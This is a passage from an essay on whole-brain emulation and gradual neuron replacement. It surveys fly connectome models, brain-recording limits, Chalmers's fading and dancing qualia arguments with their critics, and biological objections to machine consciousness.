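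The fly gives more grounds for optimism, because wiring alone explains a good deal of what it does. Mineault describes a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues that ignores nearly all of the missing details. Every neuron is an identical integrate-and-fire unit, and the strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its feeding tube, as it should.

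A wiring diagram may explain less in people than in flies. Fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and Mineault notes that their wiring provides much of what a mammal's cortex gets from learning. The memories that distinguish one person from another probably depend heavily on the strengths of synapses, which can be estimated only roughly by counting connections.

### Virtual flies

Early in 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of the fly's brain controlling a virtual body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a published connectome with existing models of the fly's body and part of its visual system, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make them work together.

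Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered by connecting the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. But after Brunton's team trained an extra network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, the fly walked realistically. All the learning took place in that extra network, so a randomly wired brain could probably have worked as well as the worm's.

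Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and helped write the 2025 report on emulation, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". A fair test would compare the connectome with a random network of the same size, and check the activity of individual neurons as well as the fly's movements.

Some researchers already compare a model's neural activity with that of living flies. A team that included Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus trained a model with the wiring of the fly's visual system to detect moving objects, and in 2024 reported that the activity it predicted agreed with recordings from real flies. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that McGill presented a model that includes the body in November 2026. The team linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons.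 When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord behaved much as it does in living flies. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This is much better evidence than a realistic walk, although it concerns one behaviour and a small part of the nervous system.

### Reading a living brain

Moravec's surgeon has to record a live brain while it works, whereas anatomists can spend years studying a dead one. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with a separate signal for each cell. The best case is the young zebrafish, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have recorded over 70,000 of them together, but only about once a second, which is far too slow to detect single pulses. A newer method is fast enough, at more than 200 readings a second, but it covers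 only a quarter to a third of the brain and has so far produced results from one fish.

In mice, the most neurons recorded is about a million, roughly 1% of the brain, again with a slow method. Electrodes can time pulses to the millisecond but reach a few thousand cells at most. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because of physical limits on what instruments can detect through living tissue.

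Moravec's procedure partly avoids those limits. The surgeon removes each layer before reading the next, so the instruments need to read at most a few millimetres deep. But they would have to record every pulse within that depth and send signals back to individual cells just as precisely. Optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons, can target small groups of cells, but even in transparent zebrafish researchers struggle to control a single neuron reliably.

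Scan-and-copy is therefore much closer than gradual replacement. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Both forecasts assume that researchers can slice up a dead brain to map it. Replacing a patient's brain layer by layer while the patient stays awake would also require instruments that nobody has yet designed.

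## Would consciousness survive the replacement?

If electronic parts did everything a person's neurons do, the person would go on talking, working and complaining of headaches as before, but it is harder to say whether they would still feel the headaches. Moravec mostly assumed they would. The philosopher David Chalmers later made the best-known argument for this view. His paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) uses gradual replacement to argue that experience would survive. The argument makes survival more plausible, but it relies on people being good judges of their own experience, and someone with a half-replaced brain might not be.

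Consciousness here means having experiences of any kind, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Philosophers call the felt qualities of these experiences qualia.

### Pylyshyn's chips and Searle's patient

Fifteen years earlier, a critic of the philosopher John Searle had used the same thought experiment. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle argued that no program is enough by itself for thinking, and that only machines with causal powers equivalent to a brain's could think. His main example was a person who speaks no Chinese but sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle thought a computer running a program doesn't understand its answers either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concluded more broadly that minds must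 come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

In *The 'causal power' of machines*, one of the replies printed alongside Searle's article, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined chips gradually replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, the person would probably keep speaking exactly as before but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn found this astonishing and thought it counted against Searle. He also disliked Searle's comparison with lactation, which requires the right chemistry. He pointed out that milk is a substance defined by its chemistry, whereas nobody thinks the brain secretes meaning.

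Someone could agree with Pylyshyn that a person with a brain of chips would mean what they say, yet doubt that the person would feel anything. In a passage of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagined a patient whose conscious experience shrinks as silicon replaces their brain, while their outward behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Eventually no experience is left, and the body carries on as usual. Searle also considered other outcomes, including paralysis, but this one shows most clearly why he thought normal behaviour could not guarantee a conscious mind.

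Chalmers found a serious problem with Searle's patient. The patient is amazed and terrified, and these new thoughts must be happening somewhere. But the remaining neurons receive the same signals as before and fire in the same pattern as when the patient was thinking about something pleasant, and Searle would hardly attribute the panic to the silicon. The patient's horror would therefore have no physical basis, which is hard to reconcile with Searle's belief that brain processes cause mental states. Searle's story works better if the patient's experience shrinks without the patient realising it.

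### Fading qualia

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of functional organization specifies how many parts the system has and what states each can be in, but not what they are made of. It also specifies how each part's next state depends on the current states of all the parts and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks a description of every neuron would probably suffice.

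He offers this as a law of nature rather than a truth of logic. He accepts that people can, without contradicting themselves, imagine an isomorph that has no experience, but they can also imagine a world where Einstein's theory of relativity is false.

Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing that it is wrong and that a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, experiences nothing. He imagines himself at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. An engineer replaces one of his neurons with a chip that converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back again. The engineer then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. This continues until no neurons remain and the result is a copy of Robot. Every system in the series behaves the same way. Since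 the first has vivid experiences and the last has none, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, one neuron could make the difference between a rich experience and none. An engineer could then turn a person's experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers adds in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that the engineer could also replace the crucial neuron in ten or more smaller pieces. Experience would then either fade over these pieces or vanish with one of them, which the engineer could divide again. If it never faded, the difference would eventually depend on a few molecules. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with a jump like that.

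If experience fades instead, there must be someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where the uniforms are bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and has only a slight twinge in his head. Yet he raves about the colours and complains about the noise and the headache. Since his brain processes information just as the original did, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. He is awake, attentive and rational, but wrong about nearly everything he is feeling. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but then they can no longer do and say the same things. He concludes that Joe's experience is probably as rich as the original's, and so is Robot's.

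Chalmers allows that consciousness might come in degrees, so his argument differs from the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, though the two look alike. He rejects the cases of faded consciousness because the people in them would be mistaken about their own experience.

Chalmers's conclusion applies to much more than silicon. An engineer could replace each neuron with a tiny person who follows written rules, then let the workers take over each other's jobs until one of them does everything and records the state of every neuron on paper. Chalmers accepts that this system, which resembles Searle's Chinese room, would be conscious, although the worker would not share its experiences. Many readers will find this at least as hard to believe as Joe's mistakes. Chalmers would answer that consciousness in a mass of neurons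 is also surprising.

The argument also depends on silicon being able to do what a neuron does. If it cannot, there are no silicon isomorphs, and the principle does not apply to the electronic brains that engineers could build. The argument therefore supports Moravec's fifth premise, that suitable hardware would be conscious, only if his fourth premise, that engineers can build it, is true. It also does not guarantee that nearly right replacements would preserve consciousness. If experience depends on organization, a small error might well cause only a small change in experience, but that is a further assumption.

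### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The fading argument doesn't rule this out, because people partway between the two could see intermediate colours just as vividly and make no large mistakes. Chalmers therefore makes a second argument about what would happen if someone could switch between the two kinds of hardware.

Suppose material affects experience, so that a silicon brain would see blue where a neural brain sees red. An engineer builds versions of the brain that are 10% silicon, 20% silicon and so on. At least one neighbouring pair must differ noticeably in colour experience, because ten changes too small to notice cannot turn red into blue. The engineer takes the circuit that differs between those two, installs a silicon version beside the neural one in a person's head, and adds a switch. As the engineer flips the switch repeatedly,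 the person looks at an apple and its colour alternates between red and blue. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person never reports a change or thinks anything is odd. In 1995 Chalmers considered this even less believable than the case of Joe.

The push button in Moravec's operation is a switch of this kind. Chalmers thought running the experiment would be pointless because everyone knows what the person would say.

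Chalmers's argument can't exclude very slight differences in shade, or changes in parts of the visual field that the person is ignoring. It also doesn't prove that speed alone couldn't change what colours look like, although Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if it did. This gap is important for Moravec, whose patients turn a dial and think a thousand times faster. An engineer can't plug a circuit running at that speed into an ordinary brain, but could slow it down first and then compare them.

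van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that a change of experience is different from an experience of change. They call the person CarboBob when the original visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. For SiliBob to notice a change, he would have to remember the red. But remembering a colour probably uses some of the same machinery as seeing it, and that machinery is now silicon. SiliBob would see blue, remember blue and correctly believe that his present experience matched his memory.

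Van Heuveln and colleagues support this with a more extreme case, in which the switch destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a silicon duplicate. The new SiliBob would be exactly the same even if CarboBob had never existed, so he could have no access to what CarboBob's experience was like. Chalmers had tried to prevent this sort of reply by limiting the switch to a tenth of the brain. He conceded that if it replaced half, one could say that a new person had come into existence who had nothing to compare. Van Heuveln and colleagues think assuming there is only one person begs the question even when the circuit is small.

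Their point about memory is stronger because it turns the mistake into a false memory of a moment ago, and false memories are far more familiar than being wrong about a headache you have now. But it works only if the same circuit handles both seeing and remembering colours. If an engineer could replace only the machinery for seeing, SiliBob would see blue, remember red and still say that nothing had changed.

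Schwitzgebel (2010) objects more directly in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He argues that if the front of the brain gets exactly the same signals after the switch, it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real difference. Chalmers has become less confident in the dancing argument. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that by 2010 Chalmers considered the fading argument the better of the two.

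### Would Joe know?

The fading argument therefore depends heavily on whether a rational, attentive person could be badly wrong about their own experience. Some neurological patients appear to be wrong in this way. People with Anton syndrome are blind, usually because of damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but insist they can see. They may describe a room they can't see and blame the lighting when they walk into furniture.

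Chalmers replies that such patients are not fully rational. The way they form beliefs is damaged, and they invent explanations to cover the gaps, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Unlike them, Joe can also catch a ball and tell similar shades of red apart. But Anton syndrome shows that someone can be conscious and sincerely report sight while probably having no visual experience. Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why Joe's mistake would be so much harder to accept than one that real patients make.

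The philosopher Ned Block, who favours a biological theory of consciousness, went further in 2023. According to Mogensen, Block argued that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are malfunctioning completely. Chalmers says Joe is healthy because he functions exactly as the original did. Block accuses Chalmers of begging the question, since the two sides disagree about whether functioning that way is enough.

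A similar difficulty concerns Joe's reports. Anyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already thinks that a system can talk convincingly about bright red while experiencing nothing. Joe's reports come from the same kind of processing, half of it in the same kind of chips, so the doubter needs a reason to trust Joe but not Robot. Chalmers answers that Joe is conscious, whereas a Robot without consciousness would contain no one who could be mistaken. But all the evidence that conscious people judge their experiences well comes from people with ordinary brains, and replacing half of a brain with chips might make those judgements unreliable.

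Some neuroscience also suggests that having an experience does not guarantee being able to report it. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local loops of activity at the back of the brain are enough for visual experience. If he is right, healthy people may have experiences that never reach the systems they use for introspection. Other researchers think that consciousness requires activity across much of the brain, which would make such experiences less likely.

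The argument isn't circular in any simple way, because Chalmers does not assume that normal behaviour guarantees consciousness. It gives people who trust introspection even in unfamiliar brains a good reason for optimism. Biological naturalists can reject it by saying that introspection would fail in this one unfamiliar case, which seems a small concession. In *Mind Uploading* he adds a simpler argument that doesn't involve introspection. Nobody can explain how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he knows of no difference in principle that favours neurons. He concludes that people should assume by default that both can be conscious, though the same ignorance might equally justify having no default.

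Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, offer a recent version of Searle's story. They hold that only a living, self-maintaining body can have experiences, and they predict that a patient's thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" remains. Their version has the same problem as Searle's. If the patient noticed this strangeness, the noticing would need some basis in the brain, but by assumption every signal there is the same as before.

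Bekkers and Ciaunica offer artificial limbs as a partial comparison. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user described a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". This is evidence that crude replacements feel wrong, but an ordinary prosthesis doesn't send the nerves the signals the old arm sent. Prosthesis users also say that the limb feels strange. A patient whose new parts matched the old ones perfectly would not say this, so the comparison doesn't apply to the perfect replacement in dispute.

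### A mind with no clear boundary

Mogensen resists the argument without claiming that Joe is wrong about his experience. Suppose that an experience is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is to H₂O. During the operation the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that what is in the patient's skull is a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze statue, but it remains a statue of Aristotle throughout.

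Vagueness of this kind can come in degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that reasonable definitions of a brain require anything from 30% to 70% of its parts to be living neurons, spread evenly over that range. If 80% are living, it is a brain on every definition. If 60% are, it is a brain on three-quarters of the definitions, so one could say that "this is a brain" is true to degree 0.75. On Mogensen's proposal, it is then also true to degree 0.75 that Joe has the original vivid experience. At no stage is it true to any degree that he has a pale one, such as seeing pink. As the replacement continues, the degree to which he has the vivid experience falls gradually to zero, with no sudden step and no period when he is definitely conscious and definitely mistaken.

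Philosophers who think every vague word has a hidden sharp boundary would still have to accept that consciousness disappears suddenly at some point. Mogensen tries to make that less strange by comparing it to writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as brightly colored until no sentence is left. Joe's experience might likewise present the world in full colour for as long as he has any experience.

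This is a better defence of sudden loss than one that Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez put forward in 2024. They supposed that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the steady level of vividness drops slowly from 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only steady level left is zero, and experience collapses. So a very small loss of neurons could have an enormous effect. But Mogensen points out that they give no reason to think vividness follows such an equation. H would also pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, so there would still be some fading.

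The proposal is harder to defend if the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that handle vision. One might expect Joe to lose his sight completely but keep his hearing, which would make him badly wrong again. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that each part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole. Then vision cannot disappear on its own, and sight and sound become doubtful together. Chalmers accepts a view of this kind, with some reservations. Lamme's local loops would count against this view, but they would also cast doubt on the claim that people can accurately report what they experience, so they don't save the fading argument.

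Mogensen's reply is coherent, but it requires that there is sometimes no fact about whether a person is having any experience. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think consciousness cannot be vague in that way. Mogensen answers that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by tiny steps, and that it would be incredible if one of those steps had switched consciousness on. His argument shows that someone can believe a silicon brain would be unconscious without accepting either of the outcomes that Chalmers finds absurd, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

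### Integrated information and simulated brains

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, rather than on what the system computes or outputs.

Kanai and Ma (2026) report in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to ordinary computers in 2024. Findlay's team argued that such a computer could reproduce everything a network of simple on-off units does without having the same experience, if the network had any. When a computer simulates a brain, each neuron is a set of numbers in memory, which the processor fetches, updates and puts back. The simulated neurons affect each other in the program, but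 the physical connections are those of the computer, whatever it is simulating.

Under the theory, therefore, the engineer who installs separate parts in the worm may preserve the physical relations that matter, as long as the insides of the parts don't disrupt them, but the engineer who writes a program does not. Moravec's surgeon also writes a program, so the theory is a much stronger objection to that version of the operation than to Moravec's schoolboy version with replacement parts.

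Chalmers's argument can be repeated against integrated information theory. In this version, a person's brain already consists of separate electronic parts, and their work is moved into a central computer one part at a time. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout. If the theory is right, the person's experience must fade, vanish or change at some point without their saying so. The theory's supporters must either accept that people could be wrong about their own experience or find a way to avoid that conclusion, such as Mogensen's.

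Integrated information theory faces a related difficulty called the unfolding argument, which Hoel (2026) recounts in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. Signals in a recurrent network can loop back to units they have already passed through, while signals in a feedforward network travel in only one direction. For any recurrent network, someone could in principle build a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The recurrent network may have a great deal of integrated information, while the feedforward one has none. The theory then assigns them very different experiences, although no experiment that relies on their outputs could tell them apart.

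Kanai and Ma defend the possibility of a conscious simulation and try to say exactly what it would have to preserve. Chalmers had argued that whether a simulation shares a property with the original depends on the property, because a simulated storm isn't wet but a simulated computer is a computer. He was answering the common objection that a simulated brain would no more be conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma's earlier theory counted two states of a system as the same if they would lead to identical outputs for every possible future series of inputs. On that test, an enormous table listing the right output for every series of inputs would be equivalent to a brain. Their new version also takes into account how each internal part would respond if someone interfered with any other part.

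They conclude that if consciousness depends on that internal structure, then anything that physically has the structure is conscious, including a simulation. Most of the disagreement is about whether consciousness does depend on it. They say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks, and supporters of integrated information theory can do so.

The new test also raises a problem for Moravec's efficient programs, each of which does the work of many neurons. Such a program might send the rest of the brain all the right signals and still have a very different internal structure. Chalmers accepts that a description coarser than the level of single neurons may be enough, but nobody knows how coarse it can be.

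*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 objections to digital consciousness, including one based on integrated information and another that consciousness might require analog processing. Someone who accepts the analog objection could let a surgeon install analog parts like those researchers connected to lobster neurons, but would refuse to become a digital program. So a patient can't settle the matter just by deciding whether they believe in functionalism. They would also have to know which functions matter and whether a particular machine physically carries them out.

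### What an observer could learn

Nobody has a "consciousness meter", as Chalmers puts it. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing what Hoel calls predictions and inferences. The theory predicts a subject's experience from what is happening inside the subject. The researchers infer the experience separately, usually from what the subject says or does. If the two consistently disagree, that is evidence against the theory.

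A perfect replacement would change the patient's brain without changing the patient's reports. A theory that requires living neurons would predict that the patient has lost all experience, while the reports would suggest a full mental life. Hoel and Johannes Kleiner count such a complete mismatch as a refutation of the theory. But they also argue that a theory is trivial if its predictions can never conflict with behaviour. A theory that equates being conscious with acting conscious has this problem, because no experiment could prove it wrong.

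A biological naturalist would not accept the refutation, because it depends on the patient's reports being good evidence after the operation. That seems a fair reply, but everyone relies on similar reports to decide what other people are experiencing, so the naturalist needs an independent reason to distrust this patient's.

Hoel thinks that theories based on continual learning can avoid both problems, partly because a network that never changes cannot substitute for one that keeps learning. If consciousness does depend on learning, a replacement part that could not learn might impair the patient's consciousness as well as the ability to form new memories.

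A successful operation would still show that electronic parts can do the work of human neurons, which would refute anyone who thinks that neurons do something no computer can reproduce. It would also prove wrong those who expect paralysis or a change of personality. If the patient instead complained that colours were fading, the engineers would look for a part whose signals differed from those of the old cells. If every signal matched and the patient still complained, they would have discovered that something they hadn't measured can affect what people say.

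Reversing the operation would not show whether the patient had been conscious while the program ran. Suppose the surgeon leaves the old tissue in place, runs the program for an hour and then switches back to the neurons. The patient is now fully biological, and nearly everyone would trust their account of what they are experiencing. They would say that the past hour had been normal. But their memories of that hour depend on the signals the brain received during it, and those were the same whether or not the patient was experiencing anything, so the patient would remember a vivid hour in either case.

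Chalmers expects partial replacements to convince most people that consciousness would survive. Once their friends and relatives had electronic parts in their heads and still behaved normally, few would seriously believe that these friends and relatives had lost their consciousness. He compares such a belief to thinking that people of another ethnicity have no inner life. He is probably right about how people would react. But those with the electronic parts would behave just as normally if they no longer had experiences, so the public would be equally convinced even if consciousness had not survived.

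## Could a mind need the fragility that machines lack?

Moravec treated the brain's need for constant upkeep as a defect. Several philosophers and scientists suspect instead that this need is part of why creatures have feelings. If they are right, a brain rebuilt from parts that don't need such upkeep might work well without feeling anything.

### From upkeep to feeling

The argument starts with a single cell. Its proteins and membranes keep breaking down, and it survives only by using food to replace them. If this repair stops for long, the cell usually dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell without anybody having decided so. Many bacteria swim towards sugar, which feeds them, and away from poisons that would kill them. Animals also have nervous systems that monitor the state of the whole body. On this view, hunger and breathlessness are what an animal feels when its body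 is struggling to maintain itself, and the rest of its feelings developed from states like these.

Nothing similar seems to be true of a robot vacuum cleaner. It drives back to its charger when the battery runs low, but if it gets stuck on the way, it will work just as well once someone carries it there. It doesn't build or repair its own parts, and it returns to the charger only because its makers designed it to.

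The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic version of the argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping its matter, an organism constantly exchanges its matter and lasts only as a form. Jonas concluded that an organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms but always needs new ones, and he thought that some faint inner life comes with this need. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), borrows Jonas's line that an organism must keep going because "to be going is its very existence". Moravec used the same turnover of matter to support pattern identity, since the pattern remains when the matter is replaced. Jonas would have added that the pattern remains only because the organism keeps working to maintain it.

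Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007) using autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had introduced for systems that continually produce their own parts and the boundary around them. A cell does this, but a car factory makes cars rather than the parts of the factory itself. Thompson pointed out that sugar is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is already responding to what the sugar means for it, and he regards minds as a richer development of this ability.

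Bacteria maintain themselves too, but most people doubt that they feel anything, and Seth does not claim that they do. If self-maintenance isn't enough for feeling, conscious animals must have something more, probably a nervous system of some kind, and a critic can ask whether that would be enough without self-maintenance. The fact that minds began in living things doesn't settle this, since flight also began with living wings and aeroplanes fly without them. Saad argues in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many links between life and mind are compatible with conscious machines, and that only a strict biological requirement would rule them out.

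### Regulating a body

Seth tries to explain what the extra thing is and why it still depends on life. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting sensory signals and correcting its errors. He thinks it handles signals from inside the body in the same way, but mainly to control the body rather than to learn about it. For instance, blood pressure rises when a person stands up, which keeps them from fainting. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this control, whereas seeing a chair mostly involves working out what is there.

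Seth accepts that a robot that needed energy and intact parts could really regulate itself, but it would lack autopoiesis because it wouldn't make its own parts. He thinks this matters because every neuron in a brain also regulates itself to stay alive, so there is no clear line between the brain's material and what the material does. To connect the two levels, he relies on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that treats staying alive as a way of reducing errors in prediction. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims, and that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

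The step from bodies to cells is the weakest part of the argument. Some hospital patients stay awake while machines oxygenate their blood, filter it and feed them. Their bodies do far less than usual to stay alive, yet nobody thinks they feel less. Seth could answer that their cells still maintain themselves. But his evidence about emotion concerns the whole body, so it does little to show that feeling depends on what happens inside each cell.

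Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio drew a more practical conclusion in a 2019 paper. They also think that feelings reflect how well an organism is staying within the limits it needs to survive. They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors. The robots would not need living cells, but they could detect damage to their own bodies and would have to act to prevent it. Man and Damasio wanted the robots to be vulnerable so that they might care about what they do, and expected such machines to have an equivalent of feeling.

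If Man and Damasio are right, Moravec's patient should keep a body with real needs. The patient in the 1989 surgery scene wakes up in a robot body, which might be enough. The danger would come later, when people strip out even their simulated bodies, as Moravec predicted in *Pigs in Cyberspace*.

### Rhythms and chemistry

Other versions depend less on staying alive and more on how nervous systems work. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith connected minds with metabolism in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he picked out two features of living brains that might matter. Neurons send signals to particular cells through synapses, and large areas of the brain also share electrical rhythms, such as the brain waves that doctors record from the scalp. He conjectures that feeling depends on the combination. At any moment, a person's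 experience blends what they see with their posture, mood and energy, and a pattern that all of these can influence together would explain why.

He supports this with experiments on flies. A team led by Martyna Grabowska showed each fly two objects that flickered at different rates, and could detect both flickers in the fly's brain activity. Flies normally attend to the larger object. When the researchers switched on a reward circuit to make the smaller one attractive, a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second synchronized with the smaller object's flicker. This links the rhythm to attention but does not show that it produces feeling. Electronic parts that passed similar currents through the same places might produce similar rhythms. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need hardware more like a nervous system than today's computers, though it "might not have to be alive".

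Ned Block reaches a similar position in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared in print in 2026. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. Gears and electrical relays can both add numbers, so they are different realizers of the same role. Block thinks consciousness might depend on the realizer as well as the role. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview that he cares about mechanisms rather than materials, so neurons that used different ions, or even some form of silicon, might support consciousness.

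Block has in mind the way brains keep converting chemical signals into electrical ones and back. He mentioned comb jellies, sea animals that have an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, and called them an evolutionary dead end. This is weak evidence, because comb jellies are still common, and a lack of complicated descendants doesn't show whether they feel. Block called the idea a speculation and gave each side a 50% chance. Godfrey-Smith offers a more ordinary explanation for the mixture of signals. Electrical connections are fast but hard to modify, while chemical synapses can change with experience. If that is all the chemistry is for, an electronic part that learned equally well could replace it.

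### A part that is nearly a neuron

Rosa Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) raises a problem that Moravec's argument would face even if functionalism is true. Cao doubts that anything very different from a brain could have the same organisation as one, because the brain's chemistry does so many jobs at once. She doesn't deny that a system with that organisation would have the same experiences.

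One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal. It passes straight through cell membranes, so it reaches cells that have no synapse with the sender. A silicon neuron would need to detect it at an enormous number of points. Another example is ATP, which supplies cells with energy but also carries messages between them. Its breakdown product, adenosine, builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy, and caffeine works by blocking its effects. A chip wouldn't need ATP as fuel, but the cells around it would still rely on ATP for signals. The chip would also have to respond to glia and change with use, as the old cell did. A device that did all this might be very close to a neuron. Cao notes that even the brain's colour could be hard to change. Being greyish pink serves no function, but there may be no set of green materials that could perform the brain's functions.

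Simulating the chemistry instead of reproducing it may be too slow for a replacement part, which has to respond to its neighbours on time. Cao points out that simulating less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes a huge amount of computing.

Timing is also Godfrey-Smith's main reason for doubting that a perfect functional duplicate is possible. If each electronic part responded one millisecond late, a signal crossing 20 of them would arrive 20 milliseconds late, which is half a cycle of a rhythm that repeats 25 times a second. Two areas that had been in step would then be exactly out of step. He expects such differences to add up during a gradual replacement until behaviour and experience both change, in which case the fading qualia argument would not apply, because it assumes that behaviour stays the same.

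Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy. A cell might respond to the same input in any of several ways, so a replacement need only stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change each time they operate, so small differences compound. But noise would compound in the original brain too. If a few ions had moved differently this morning, the same person would have had a slightly different day. The real danger is a bias shared by all the parts, such as the delay of one millisecond, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

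Brains also tolerate much chemical change. Coffee drinkers stay conscious even though caffeine interferes with adenosine signals throughout their brains. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the stable patterns in living things to the shape of a tornado, which persists while the air in it swirls. So Cao has shown that an exact match would be extremely hard to build, but not that consciousness requires one. She is optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities, which fits the success of the lobster circuits and memory prostheses.

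### Computations tied to one device

A related argument uses Hinton's distinction between mortal and immortal computation. Seth reasons that brains use too little energy to run immortal computations, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal and tied to living tissue. In a 2024 paper on mortal computation, Johannes Kleiner used a formal proof to argue similarly that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, so ordinary digital machines cannot have it.

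Seth points out that someone who believes consciousness is a computation would normally expect an accurate simulation of a mortal computation to be conscious too, and a digital computer could run that simulation. To avoid the contradiction, Kleiner would have to say that the simulation carries out a different computation, even if its results are the same. The energy argument doesn't help to decide this. It shows that brains don't use the energy needed for digital precision, but a surgeon with a large enough power supply could supply that energy for the patient.

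### Faithful or durable

If Moravec's surgeon copies a neuron closely enough to be safe, the replacement may need the same food, oxygen and repair, and then it will be about as fragile. A tougher replacement has to work differently, and the difference might be in whatever produces feeling.

Seth's paper gives an example of how this could happen. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggested in 2023 that neurons fire some of their pulses to protect themselves, because firing prevents harmful oxygen compounds from building up inside the cell. An electronic part doesn't have this problem, but if it leaves out the protective pulses, its neighbours receive different signals. Engineers could make it fire at the right times by giving it a metabolism like the old cell's, but then it would also die without oxygen.

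The replacement part could escape this dilemma by calculating what the old cell's chemistry would have been doing and firing whenever the cell would have fired. It would then send the signals of a vulnerable cell without being vulnerable. This would take a lot of computation if a neuron has thousands of such quirks, but Cao considers that an engineering problem, and a partial solution might be good enough. The dilemma is inescapable only if feeling depends on the need itself, rather than on anything the need causes a neuron to do.

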